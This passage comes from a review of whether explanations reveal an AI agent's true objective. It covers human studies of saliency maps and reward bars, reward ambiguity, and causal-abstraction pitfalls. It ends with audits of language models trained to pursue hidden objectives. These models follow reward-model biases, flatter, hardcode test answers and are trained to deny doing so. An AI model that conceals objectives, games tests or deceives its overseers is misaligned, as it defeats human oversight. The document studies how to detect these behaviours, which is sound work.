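Guessing among three possible answers would be correct about 33% of the time, so the people who watched videos did no better than chance. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference between 44% and 55% could easily be due to chance.

The Pac-Man result is partly circular. The reward settings were a poor guide to those agents' priorities, since the maze contains far more ordinary pills than ghosts. So Septon and colleagues chose the correct answers by looking at the agents' actions and Q-values over several games. But the reward bars also show Q-values, so people who picked the tallest bar would tend to agree with the researchers, even if the bar was misleading. The driving study is better evidence, because its answers came from the reward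 settings.

Another complication is that the bars came from HRA. Its values produce the agent's decisions, but they don't predict well what the agent will collect because they ignore later trade-offs between components.

This may have made the task easier. If trade-offs have less effect on a bar, its height may be a clearer sign of how much the designers rewarded that behaviour, which is what participants had to identify. The study shows that people can read priorities from such bars, but the participants might still have been wrong about what the agent would do. The study didn't include bars from drQ, the more accurate method, and those could have been easier or harder to use.

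### Do saliency maps add anything to a video?

The saliency maps in the study by Towers and colleagues were still images, which could have put them at a disadvantage. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, made a fairer comparison by showing some participants videos with saliency maps and others the same videos without them. They trained one Pac-Man agent on the ordinary reward, one on a reward for power pills only, and one with a large extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. The 133 participants chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct choices and losing points for wrong ones.

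| Moments in the video | Average score without saliency | Average score with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Typical moments | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Policy summary | 2.50 | 2.55 |

The choice of moments mattered much more than the saliency maps. When the moments were typical ones, the maps may even have made the agent's goal harder to identify, but the researchers tested only for an improvement.

Saliency maps did slightly better when people described the strategies in writing. Among those who saw policy summaries, adding saliency maps raised the average score from 1.50 to 2.13, which was marginally significant (p = 0.088). The gain came mainly from people realising that the agents relied most on the area around Pac-Man. The policy summaries helped people identify goals such as eating power pills. In a shorter account of the study, Huber, Weitz and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for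 identifying what the agent responds to, and policy summaries for identifying what it is trying to do. This is good evidence for the distinction between perception and goals, although a policy summary only shows behaviour, without giving a reason for it.

Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers about strategy mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, some people thought highlighting spread across the screen was a sign of a good agent that considered more information, when the agent hadn't yet learned what was important.

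Training might help people use saliency maps. When participants had to choose which of two agents performed better, those with AI experience did better with saliency maps than without. But this finding comes from only 17 people, four or five in each group, and the researchers did not test it further.

### Predicting a move without knowing the goal

Counterfactual explanations show how a situation would have to change for the agent to act differently. Suppose Pac-Man takes a long route to a pill. If he would take the short route with the ghost removed, he was probably avoiding the ghost.

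Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, trained a network to produce counterfactual images and tested them on people. Participants again had to identify the most important objects for three Pac-Man agents, which had learned to pursue blue ghosts, pursue power pills or avoid ghosts. Out of 3 possible correct answers, participants averaged 0.80 without counterfactual images, 1.18 with images from an older method and 1.65 with images from the new one. The researchers place their result between those of the earlier studies of saliency maps and reward bars, but this ranking is rough because the tasks and scoring were different.

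The images were often wrong about the agent. When the researchers fed them to the agents, the agents took the intended action for only 46–59% of the new images and 20–28% of the older ones. People may have learned which objects mattered by seeing which ones kept changing, even when some images were inaccurate. An explanation can therefore help people without being faithful to the agent.

Identifying the right objects also didn't help people choose agents that would score more points or survive longer. Huber, Demmler and colleagues think this was because choosing well requires knowledge of the game too. People often assume that a Pac-Man agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive one can score many points by eating blue ghosts.

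A related method, RACCER, looks for alternative situations that the agent could reach in a few likely steps. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) compared it with GANterfactual-RL in a small grid game where the agent has to shoot a dragon. They trained one agent to avoid heavily penalized actions and another to finish quickly. The first agent walked around walls, while the second knocked them down.

Of the 121 participants left after screening, those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted 76.19% of the agents' moves correctly, compared with 70.94% for the other group, a significant difference. The participants then said which agent they would use to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%. This difference was not significant, and guessing would give 50%.

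These people could predict about three moves in four but could barely tell the agents apart by their priorities, probably because the agents differed most clearly when they met a wall. In many other situations, someone could predict the next move knowing only that both agents were trying to shoot the dragon. Testing whether people can predict an agent's actions, as Iyer and colleagues did for their object maps, may therefore be a poor way to find out whether they know its goal.

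More explanation can also make predictions worse. For three of the 14 decisions in the study by Anderson and colleagues, people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars predicted least accurately, and people who saw only the game predicted most accurately. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Some said they struggled to combine so much information.

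### Confidence and the feeling of understanding

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation was clear or helpful, which is easier than testing what they learned but can be misleading. Towers and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer. The table combines the answers marked "confident" and "very confident".

| Explanation | Share of answers given with confidence | Accuracy of those answers |
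|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 68% | 57% |
| Expected rewards | 45% | 37% |
| Next action | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% |

People were confident in nearly half of their answers about saliency maps, and those answers were no better than guesses. For the next-action explanation, "very confident" answers were right only 20.8% of the time. Confidence was more informative for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones. Confidence seems to have been a useful sign of accuracy only when the explanation itself was useful, and an overseer wouldn't know in advance whether it was.

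People's ratings of their own understanding did not reliably reflect how accurately they identified the goal. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their understanding at 3.56 for the videos and 3.50 for the next-action sentences, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They gave the lowest rating, 3.01, to the expected rewards, which led to the second-highest number of correct answers.

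Other studies have also found that people's opinions of explanations don't always match how much the explanations help them. In the Pac-Man study of counterfactuals, people who saw no counterfactual images were significantly more satisfied than those who saw the older method's images, even though they understood the agents less well. Participants found RACCER's explanations more useful and complete than the alternative, but were no better at telling the two agents apart. In the driving study, reward bars improved people's answers without increasing their confidence or satisfaction.

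In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation. They also see a role for people's opinions of the explanation, which is reasonable because people may refuse to use one they dislike. But an overseer who feels sure of an agent's goal after reading an explanation should still test that belief.

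### Explanations for working with an agent

Recent studies have examined how explanations affect people who work with agents or teach them. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested subgoal-based explanations in Overcooked-AI, a game where a person and an agent make soup together. The agent's high-level policy chooses among subtasks such as putting an onion in the pot. Some of the 38 participants received text or spoken messages about the current subtask.

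The messages did not significantly affect team performance. Spoken messages also weakened people's sense of partnership with the agent, perhaps because speech led them to expect a more cooperative partner. These results are disappointing for subgoal explanations because the messages reported choices that actually directed the agent's actions. However, both players already knew that the goal was to serve soup. Knowing the current subtask could still help someone who doesn't know the agent's goal.

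*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) used graphs of how quantities in a strategy game, such as the number of enemy barracks, affect one another. Experts in an exploratory study found the graphs useful for inspecting high-level strategies. This finding is helpful, but it is mostly evidence about the experts' opinions.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) comes closer to correcting a wrong objective. It considers a robot that learns a reward by watching people demonstrate a task. If someone shows the robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table, and the cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time, the robot can't determine whether the distance is unimportant or the person wasn't thinking about it. The system looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, tells the person which one it is uncertain about, and asks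 for more examples.

In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after these explanations than after no guidance or after watching the robot's behaviour. This is promising because the person learns where the robot's objective might be wrong before the robot damages anything. However, the system's questions can cover only features on its list, so they would leave out distance to the laptop if it weren't listed. A language model helps to decide which of the listed features are likely to matter.

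### How far can we compare the levels?

These results don't justify ranking the levels of explanation, for example by placing reward components above saliency maps, because the explanations also differed in other ways. In the study by Towers and colleagues, the most successful explanation was a video of the agent playing over many steps, while the least successful was a still image about a single move. People may have done better with the video because it covered a longer period, because it was a video, or because it showed real behaviour. The video also doesn't belong to any of the five levels, since it gives no reason for the agent's actions.

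The studies that added explanations to the same material are more useful for comparing levels. Anderson and colleagues showed every group the same decisions, and Huber, Weitz and colleagues used the same videos with and without saliency maps. Their results modestly favour reward bars over saliency maps. None of the studies described here tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from a list of objects or from concepts found inside its network, and the subgoal study measured only teamwork.

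Several of the studies also made the task easier by giving people a list that included the right answer. An overseer who has never considered that a CoinRun agent might be heading for the wall has a much harder problem than someone choosing between "coin" and "wall". *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a test of this kind for language models, in which people had to pick the true objective from a list that also contained three plausible false ones. Anderson and colleagues asked an open question instead, and only 8 of 124 people reported the agent's unfounded fear.

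Most of the participants were not experts, and many had little time. The median participant in the study by Towers and colleagues finished the survey in about 14 minutes. An engineer who spent a week with the same explanations would probably learn more from them, especially from the graphs of expected rewards. But expertise doesn't guarantee caution, since the untested claims about saliency maps that Atrey and colleagues collected came from published research papers.

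The most serious limitation is that the researchers gave the agents different goals on purpose, usually by changing the reward. Towers and colleagues define an agent's goal as the reward function it maximises. This is a sensible way to give a survey a correct answer, but it favours explanations based on rewards, because they show that answer directly. For example, the minus sign on the graph made the life-losing agent easy to identify. An agent can also learn a goal that differs from its reward. In CoinRun, the coin was the only source of reward, but the agents had learned to go right.

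A better test would use two CoinRun agents, one trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level and one trained with the coin in random places. Participants would see explanations of both agents' decisions in levels with the coin at the end, then predict which agent would collect the coin if it were moved. The researchers could check the predictions by moving it. None of these studies included such a pair of agents.

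## Why can an explanation at any level miss a wrong objective?

Even a perfect reader could miss a wrong objective, though the people in these studies might have done better with more time or clearer charts. The agent's behaviour may fit several objectives, the explanation may lack a term for the one the agent pursues, or it may not describe what the network does. Changing the level of abstraction removes none of these problems.

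### One behaviour, many rewards

Suppose a game has three states: a start, a bridge and a coin. From the start, the agent can wait or step onto the bridge. From the bridge, it can go back or take the coin, which ends the game. The only reward is 10 for taking the coin, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to cross the bridge and take the coin.

Now give each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* to

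$$R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. If the bridge has a potential of 20 and the other two states have 0, the rewards change as follows.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Start to bridge | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 |
| Bridge to start | 0 | 0 + 0 − 20 = −20 |
| Bridge to coin | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |

The best policy is the same with the rewards in the last column, even though anyone reading them would think the agent wants to be on the bridge and dislikes coins. On the bridge, taking the coin is still better because it yields −10, while going back yields −20 and leads to a state worth 8.1 after discounting, for a total of −11.9. The agent also gains nothing by stepping on and off the bridge, because the later loss of 20 is worth 18 after discounting and cancels the gain from stepping on.

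The potentials cancel in this way along every route, leaving only the starting state's potential. All the Q-values in a state therefore shift by the same amount. On the bridge, they change from 10 and 8.1 to −10 and −11.9, and the coin is still better by 1.9. An explanation that reported these Q-values would make the two agents look like opposites, although they always act the same way.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this kind never changes the best policy, and that any other added reward might change it unless we know more about the environment. Even a recording of the whole training process may not reveal which reward the agent learned from. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed that an agent learning from the original reward makes the same updates as one learning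 from the shaped reward if its initial Q-values are raised by the potentials.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards that would make a given policy optimal. This set always includes a reward of 0 for everything, since every policy is then equally good. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extended the analysis to other kinds of evidence, such as people's comparisons of two paths, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even with unlimited evidence, several rewards often fit equally well.

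Some of this ambiguity shouldn't worry an overseer. If someone added a direct path from the start to the coin, that path would be worth 10 and the route over the bridge 9 under either reward in the table. Both agents would then skip the bridge, including the one whose goal seemed to be reaching it.

The danger comes from two rewards that agree in the training levels but differ elsewhere. Suppose the third state contains both the coin and the right-hand wall. A reward of 10 for reaching the coin is then identical to a reward of 10 for reaching the wall, and no amount of behaviour in this game can distinguish them. Behaviour in a second game, with the coin elsewhere, could distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity.

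### Objectives missing from the vocabulary

An overseer who can look inside the network has more evidence than behaviour alone provides, but still has to describe what they find using the available objects, concepts or reward components. If "right-hand wall" is not among these, the explanation will attribute the wall's effect to something that is.

Suppose an overseer wants to explain a CoinRun agent's expected reward, which is 9 when the end of the level is in view and 0 otherwise. The overseer's list of concepts includes "coin in view" but not "wall in view". In training, the coin and the wall always appear together, so this formula fits every frame exactly:

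$$\text{expected reward} = 9 \times \text{coin}$$

The formula attributes the wall's entire effect to the coin. Because it leaves no error, the overseer has no sign that a concept is missing.

Adding the wall to the list is not enough. The formula becomes

$$\text{expected reward} = a \times \text{coin} + b \times \text{wall}$$

and it fits the training frames whenever *a* + *b* = 9. The coin could get 9 and the wall 0, or the other way round. A method that has to pick one answer will do so for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, such as a preference for equal shares. One frame that shows the wall without the coin would settle the matter. If the expected reward is still 9, then *b* is 9.

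Heatmaps and methods that find their own concepts don't need a fixed list, but a person still has to put what they show into words.

In an extreme case, the agent might divide up the world so differently that people have no word for its objective. Researchers call this ontology mismatch. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if a question concerns something with no counterpart in the agent's model of the world, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

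### Swapping one number inside a network

Even if the vocabulary is adequate, an explanation such as "it locates the coin and then plans a route there" may not describe the network. This explanation is a small algorithm, and causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm counts as a correct simplified description of a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a way to avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to the network's workings.

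The main test is the interchange intervention. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network adds *x* and *y*, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds *z*. The test has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3). The intermediate sum is 3 and the output is 6.
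2. Run it on (4, 5, 6). The intermediate sum is 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the intermediate sum with 9. The output is now 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Do the same to the network. Record the activations of the chosen neurons for (4, 5, 6), insert them while the network processes (1, 2, 3), and check whether it outputs 12.

The outputs have to match for every pair of inputs, because a single pair can mislead. A network that stored *y* + *z* in those neurons would also output 12 in this example, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. If the second input were (4, 5, 9), the first hypothesis would still predict 12, but the alternative would predict 15.

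The test can fail, which is a strength. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried it on two networks that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The network that got 88% right partly matched an algorithm based on logic, but the one that got 46% right showed no such match.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Networks often spread a quantity across many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into a new set of numbers. They swap one of the new numbers and convert everything back. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a popular method for training such a map. The method originally allowed only rotations.

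Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- every layer can still lead to any of the outputs;
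- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Many practical networks come close to meeting these conditions.

The adding network shows roughly why this works. Its activations identify all three inputs, so a complicated enough map can compute *x* + *y* from them even if the network never does. After the swap, the map can convert the result into whatever activations make the network output the right total, so the explanation can wrongly attribute the map's computation to the network.

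Sutter, Minder and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a flexible map, an algorithm for this task perfectly matched untrained models, whose parameters were still random. But a map did badly when tested on names that weren't in its training data.

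Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof but argue that a match is only the minimum requirement. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. In one task they discuss, the answer is yes if two pairs of pictures both match or both differ. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. A circuit could instead check the first pair but compute the final answer directly from all four pictures. Whether the second pair matches can be calculated from these two results, so a map can include that step and the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm, even though no part of it checks the second pair separately.

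A child who really uses the obvious algorithm on shapes and faces should also be able to use it on arrows. A map that merely fits the original pictures gives no reason to expect this. Failure on unseen names is a similar sign that a map may fit only the original examples. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) raises the related concern that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each concept.

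Another response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. This rules out the most contrived matches, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it isn't a complete solution. To adapt their idea to CoinRun, suppose a network holds two numbers. The first is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second, which is always 0.5, makes the agent go right if it is positive and left if it is negative.

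The numbers are (1, 0.5) with the coin on the right and (−1, 0.5) with the coin on the left. The agent goes right in both cases. Suppose a researcher starts with the first case and swaps in the second case's value along the diagonal between the two numbers. This lowers both numbers by 1, giving (0, −0.5), and the agent goes left. The swap makes the agent seem to follow the coin because it turns a difference in the first number, which the agent doesn't use, into a change in the second, which controls movement. Running the agent with the coin on the left would expose the mistake.

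If the network already gives the right answers, its behaviour can't expose the mistake. Sutter, Yao and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and looked for a variable that records whether to carry the one. Using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a direction that seemed to control this. Copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps worked well. But when they removed the two dimensions the map had used, accuracy was still 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. They caution that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

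None of these experiments involved looking for an agent's objective, so they don't show how often agents' objectives are mistaken in this way. The edits to the Sokoban agent's plan are probably less vulnerable to such mistakes, because the researchers trained their probes to predict the plan, not to change the agent's route.

### Levels where the objectives disagree

Situations in which the candidate objectives call for different actions help with all of these problems. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define such situations using a true goal and a proxy goal that fits most of the training. A game level is distinguishing if a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal and still fall well short of the best possible return for the true one. Moving the coin doesn't make a level distinguishing if the coin still lies on the only path to the wall.

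Including a few training levels where the coin is away from the wall may not prevent the problem. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the coin is away from the wall in 1% of levels. The average return of an agent that always heads for the wall is then at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best, it could accept this one, however badly the agent does in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result.

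They propose training for minimax regret instead. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible return minus the agent's own:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

where *V* is the expected return of a policy on level θ. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignored the coin would soon face level after level with the coin somewhere else. The researchers proved that a policy within 0.02 of the lowest possible worst-case regret falls at most 0.02 short of the best return on any mix of the available levels. This assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, and the guarantee is weaker if it can't.

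They tested the idea in three games where a mouse moves through a maze. The table shows roughly what share of the training levels had to be distinguishing before ordinary training, which chooses levels at random, produced the right goal.

| Game | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
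| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Training based on regret usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the first game, every version of it worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best version worked in all three games even at 0.001%, but the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, which is an unrealistic advantage. When the same method had to estimate that return from the agent's own play, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The estimates were unreliable because high scores on the distinguishing levels were hard to get by chance.

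The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to guess the proxy goal in advance. However, the adversary must be able to find or create levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, and the reward must be correct in those levels. An overseer could use a similar search to find levels for testing a finished agent.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

Another way to choose tests is to predict which goals the training probably produced. Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to do this for their agents, which seek coloured shapes in mazes. They extended their study to 298 agents, some trained with a distracting object in the maze.

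The method gives each colour and each shape a value and adds the two to get an object's value. Training on an object raises the values of its colour and shape until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at 0, and colour and shape are equally easy to learn.

| Stage | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
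| After further training on a black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

At the start of the second stage, the black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape, so black and cross gain only 1 each. Red keeps its value of 2. If the agent then had to choose between a red diamond and a black diamond, under this method it would choose the red one with probability σ(2 − 1), or about 73%, even though its latest goal was black. An overseer who knew only about the second stage would probably expect the opposite.

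The calculation reproduces the persistence of earlier preferences and two other patterns that Brown and Young found in their agents. Features that appeared in both stages became more valuable, and they limited how much value new features gained. The full method also estimates how readily the agents pick up each feature and how training on one feature affects the value of another.

The method predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives the researchers tried. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it could also predict the preferences of agents trained in two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the method may not yet capture the effects of order correctly. All the agents used the same type of network and training algorithm, in one kind of maze.

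The vocabulary problem affects this method too. It assigns values only to colours and shapes, so it could not predict that an agent would head for the top right corner. But within that vocabulary, it can help the overseer choose which pairs of objects to test.

### What if nobody can check the answer?

Another approach is to train the agent to answer questions honestly and then ask it what it is doing. Getting an AI system to report what it believes, including about things that people can't observe, is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues proved that a large class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

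Suppose an engineer trains an agent to say whether pieces of code are correct, and the engineer's feedback is always right. The agent could earn full marks by giving its own best judgement or by predicting what the engineer would conclude. These two policies differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer. The result is worse if the engineer's feedback contains mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, because every fully capable agent will learn to reproduce them.

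Friedl and colleagues also proved a version for goals in general. If two goals have the same best policies in training but diverge badly elsewhere, such a method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one.

The proofs assume an idealised agent that chooses the best policy for its goal in every situation. They also assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so they don't cover ontology mismatch. Without the second assumption, honesty would probably be harder to achieve.

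The most important assumption is that the training method doesn't favour some equally capable agents over others. Real training often does; Brown and Young's agents, for example, tended to learn shape more readily than colour. The proof also doesn't cover a method that examines the network and favours honest agents. The result therefore shows that good feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but not that dishonest agents are likely.

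This is compatible with the minimax regret guarantee, which requires a correct reward in the distinguishing levels. In CoinRun, a designer can provide one by moving the coin and checking whether the agent collects it, but the engineer can't do the same for a flaw that nobody can find.

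## Do the findings hold for language-model agents?

Coding agents are usually built on a language model, a network that learns to predict text and then to follow instructions. The agent acts by writing a command, reading the result and writing the next command. In the games described so far, researchers knew the true reward and could move the coin. A language model's objective is much harder to check, so researchers often test explanations on models in which they have planted an objective or a habit.

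### Counterparts for four of the five levels

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a program that fails a test, and it starts by opening the test file. The table gives an invented explanation of that step at each level.

| Level | Nearest counterpart | The step, explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Tokens, the words and word fragments in the input | The line reporting the failed test had the largest effect. |
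| Objects | None that is clear | |
| Concepts | Neurons, or features that a sparse autoencoder finds | A feature for "expected output" was active and made opening the file more likely. |
| Reward components | Scores from a rubric or a reward model with several parts | The finished job earns marks for passing tests and for readable code. |
| Subgoals | Plans and reasoning that the agent writes down | The agent wrote that it needed to find out what the test checks. |

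Opening the file makes sense both for an agent whose goal is a working program and for one whose goal is only to pass the test. All four explanations fit both agents, as they did for the two CoinRun agents at the pit.

Token attribution works much like blurring a patch of the screen. A simple version removes token *i* from the input *x* and measures how much less likely the action *a* becomes:

$$A_i = \log p(a \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x_{\text{without } i})$$

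If removing a token lowers the probability of opening the file from 0.8 to 0.2, the token's score is log 4, or about 1.39. Text has an advantage over pixels because replacing one sentence often produces a message that somebody could have sent, whereas the game could never have drawn a blurred frame. On a long task, though, the agent also reads its own earlier notes. If the most influential tokens are in one of those notes, the overseer has to ask why the agent wrote it.

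Files, users and emails are objects in a sense, but the agent receives them as text, and no short list of properties covers what matters about them. An overseer therefore can't expect a complete list of what the agent checks, such as the one the decision tree provides for DistShift.

Reward components also have only a loose match in language models. Many language models learn from a reward model, a separate network that scores their responses during training. Some reward models give several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for accuracy, and a rubric does the same with written criteria. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for accuracy gets a total of 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75. This breakdown explains why training favoured a response, but it isn't the agent's own forecast. A drQ agent picks its action by adding up its component values, while a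 language model normally picks its next word without calculating these scores.

### A planted objective and four teams

In the closest thing to a direct test, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, including things users wouldn't want.

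*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the training, which had two stages. In the first, the model read synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a preference against advising people to see a doctor. In the second, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and not to admit it.

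Like the displaced coin, the five remaining preferences could distinguish between two explanations of the model's behavior. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not be expected to show the other five. Marks and colleagues found that their model also showed preferences it had only seen described in text, so "do what reward models like" described it better than a list of habits would.

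Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. Because all three had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

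Later work suggests that the autoencoder's training data mattered a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that when Bricken and colleagues repeated the audit with automated investigators, the investigators could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, but failed with one trained on text without the synthetic documents. The autoencoder may have worked partly as an elaborate way to search for those documents. This is a serious limitation, since a wrong objective that arises by accident may have no document describing it, just as nobody wrote "go right" in CoinRun's training levels.

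Inverse reinforcement learning needs neither the weights nor the documents, because it infers a reward from what the model writes. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied it to small language models that had learned to produce less toxic text. The best recovered rewards agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but the researchers also met the familiar problem that several rewards can fit the same behaviour. For the model with the hidden objective, a reward for 47 separate habits would fit the trained behaviour as well as a reward for pleasing reward models. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to test one of the other five preferences, and it is hard to see how they would choose it without already suspecting the answer.

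### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Four teams and one model aren't enough to compare tools, and people who know the answer can't take part again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an automated investigator and 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, two models were trained on example conversations and two on documents describing it. One model in each pair then received weaker training against confessing the behaviour, and the other received stronger training.

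The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each combination of target model and tool had 16 runs.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
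| Writing the user's side of the chat, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the reply begins, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Those three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the chat format. The helper, another language model that writes many varied inputs, made a large difference mainly because the investigator used the tools badly on its own. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it.

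None of the three best tools looks inside the network. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five that do, including sparse autoencoders. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference to the rate on the matching models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

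Internal tools could still be very useful in some cases. On one model, the investigator found the opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The active features concerned regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask the model about AI policy. Heatmaps likewise suggested what to test next for the Sonic agent. Text completion with a helper was more successful than the sparse autoencoder, finding the opposition in 15 of 16 runs.

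Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and no internal tool helped reveal this. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. That clue was enough for the investigator to succeed in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

The investigator also overlooked good evidence. One model wrote code that gave the right answers only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering models towards honesty produced misleading evidence instead, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have.

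These results are about hidden behaviours, which are in one respect easier to find than a hidden objective. An investigator can report that a model flatters people without saying what the flattery is for. In the audit by Marks and colleagues, finding the chocolate would not have been enough, because investigators had to identify the objective behind it. The success rates also depended heavily on the training, averaging 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations. Marks and colleagues' model had learned about its objective from documents, so it may have been unusually easy to audit. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better with all the tools.

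### Putting activations into words

Activation oracles, one of the internal tools in AuditBench, are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). An overseer could ask whether the other model is trying to please a reward model, without having to interpret a list of features. On the AI regulation model, an oracle helped the investigator succeed in 14 of 16 runs.

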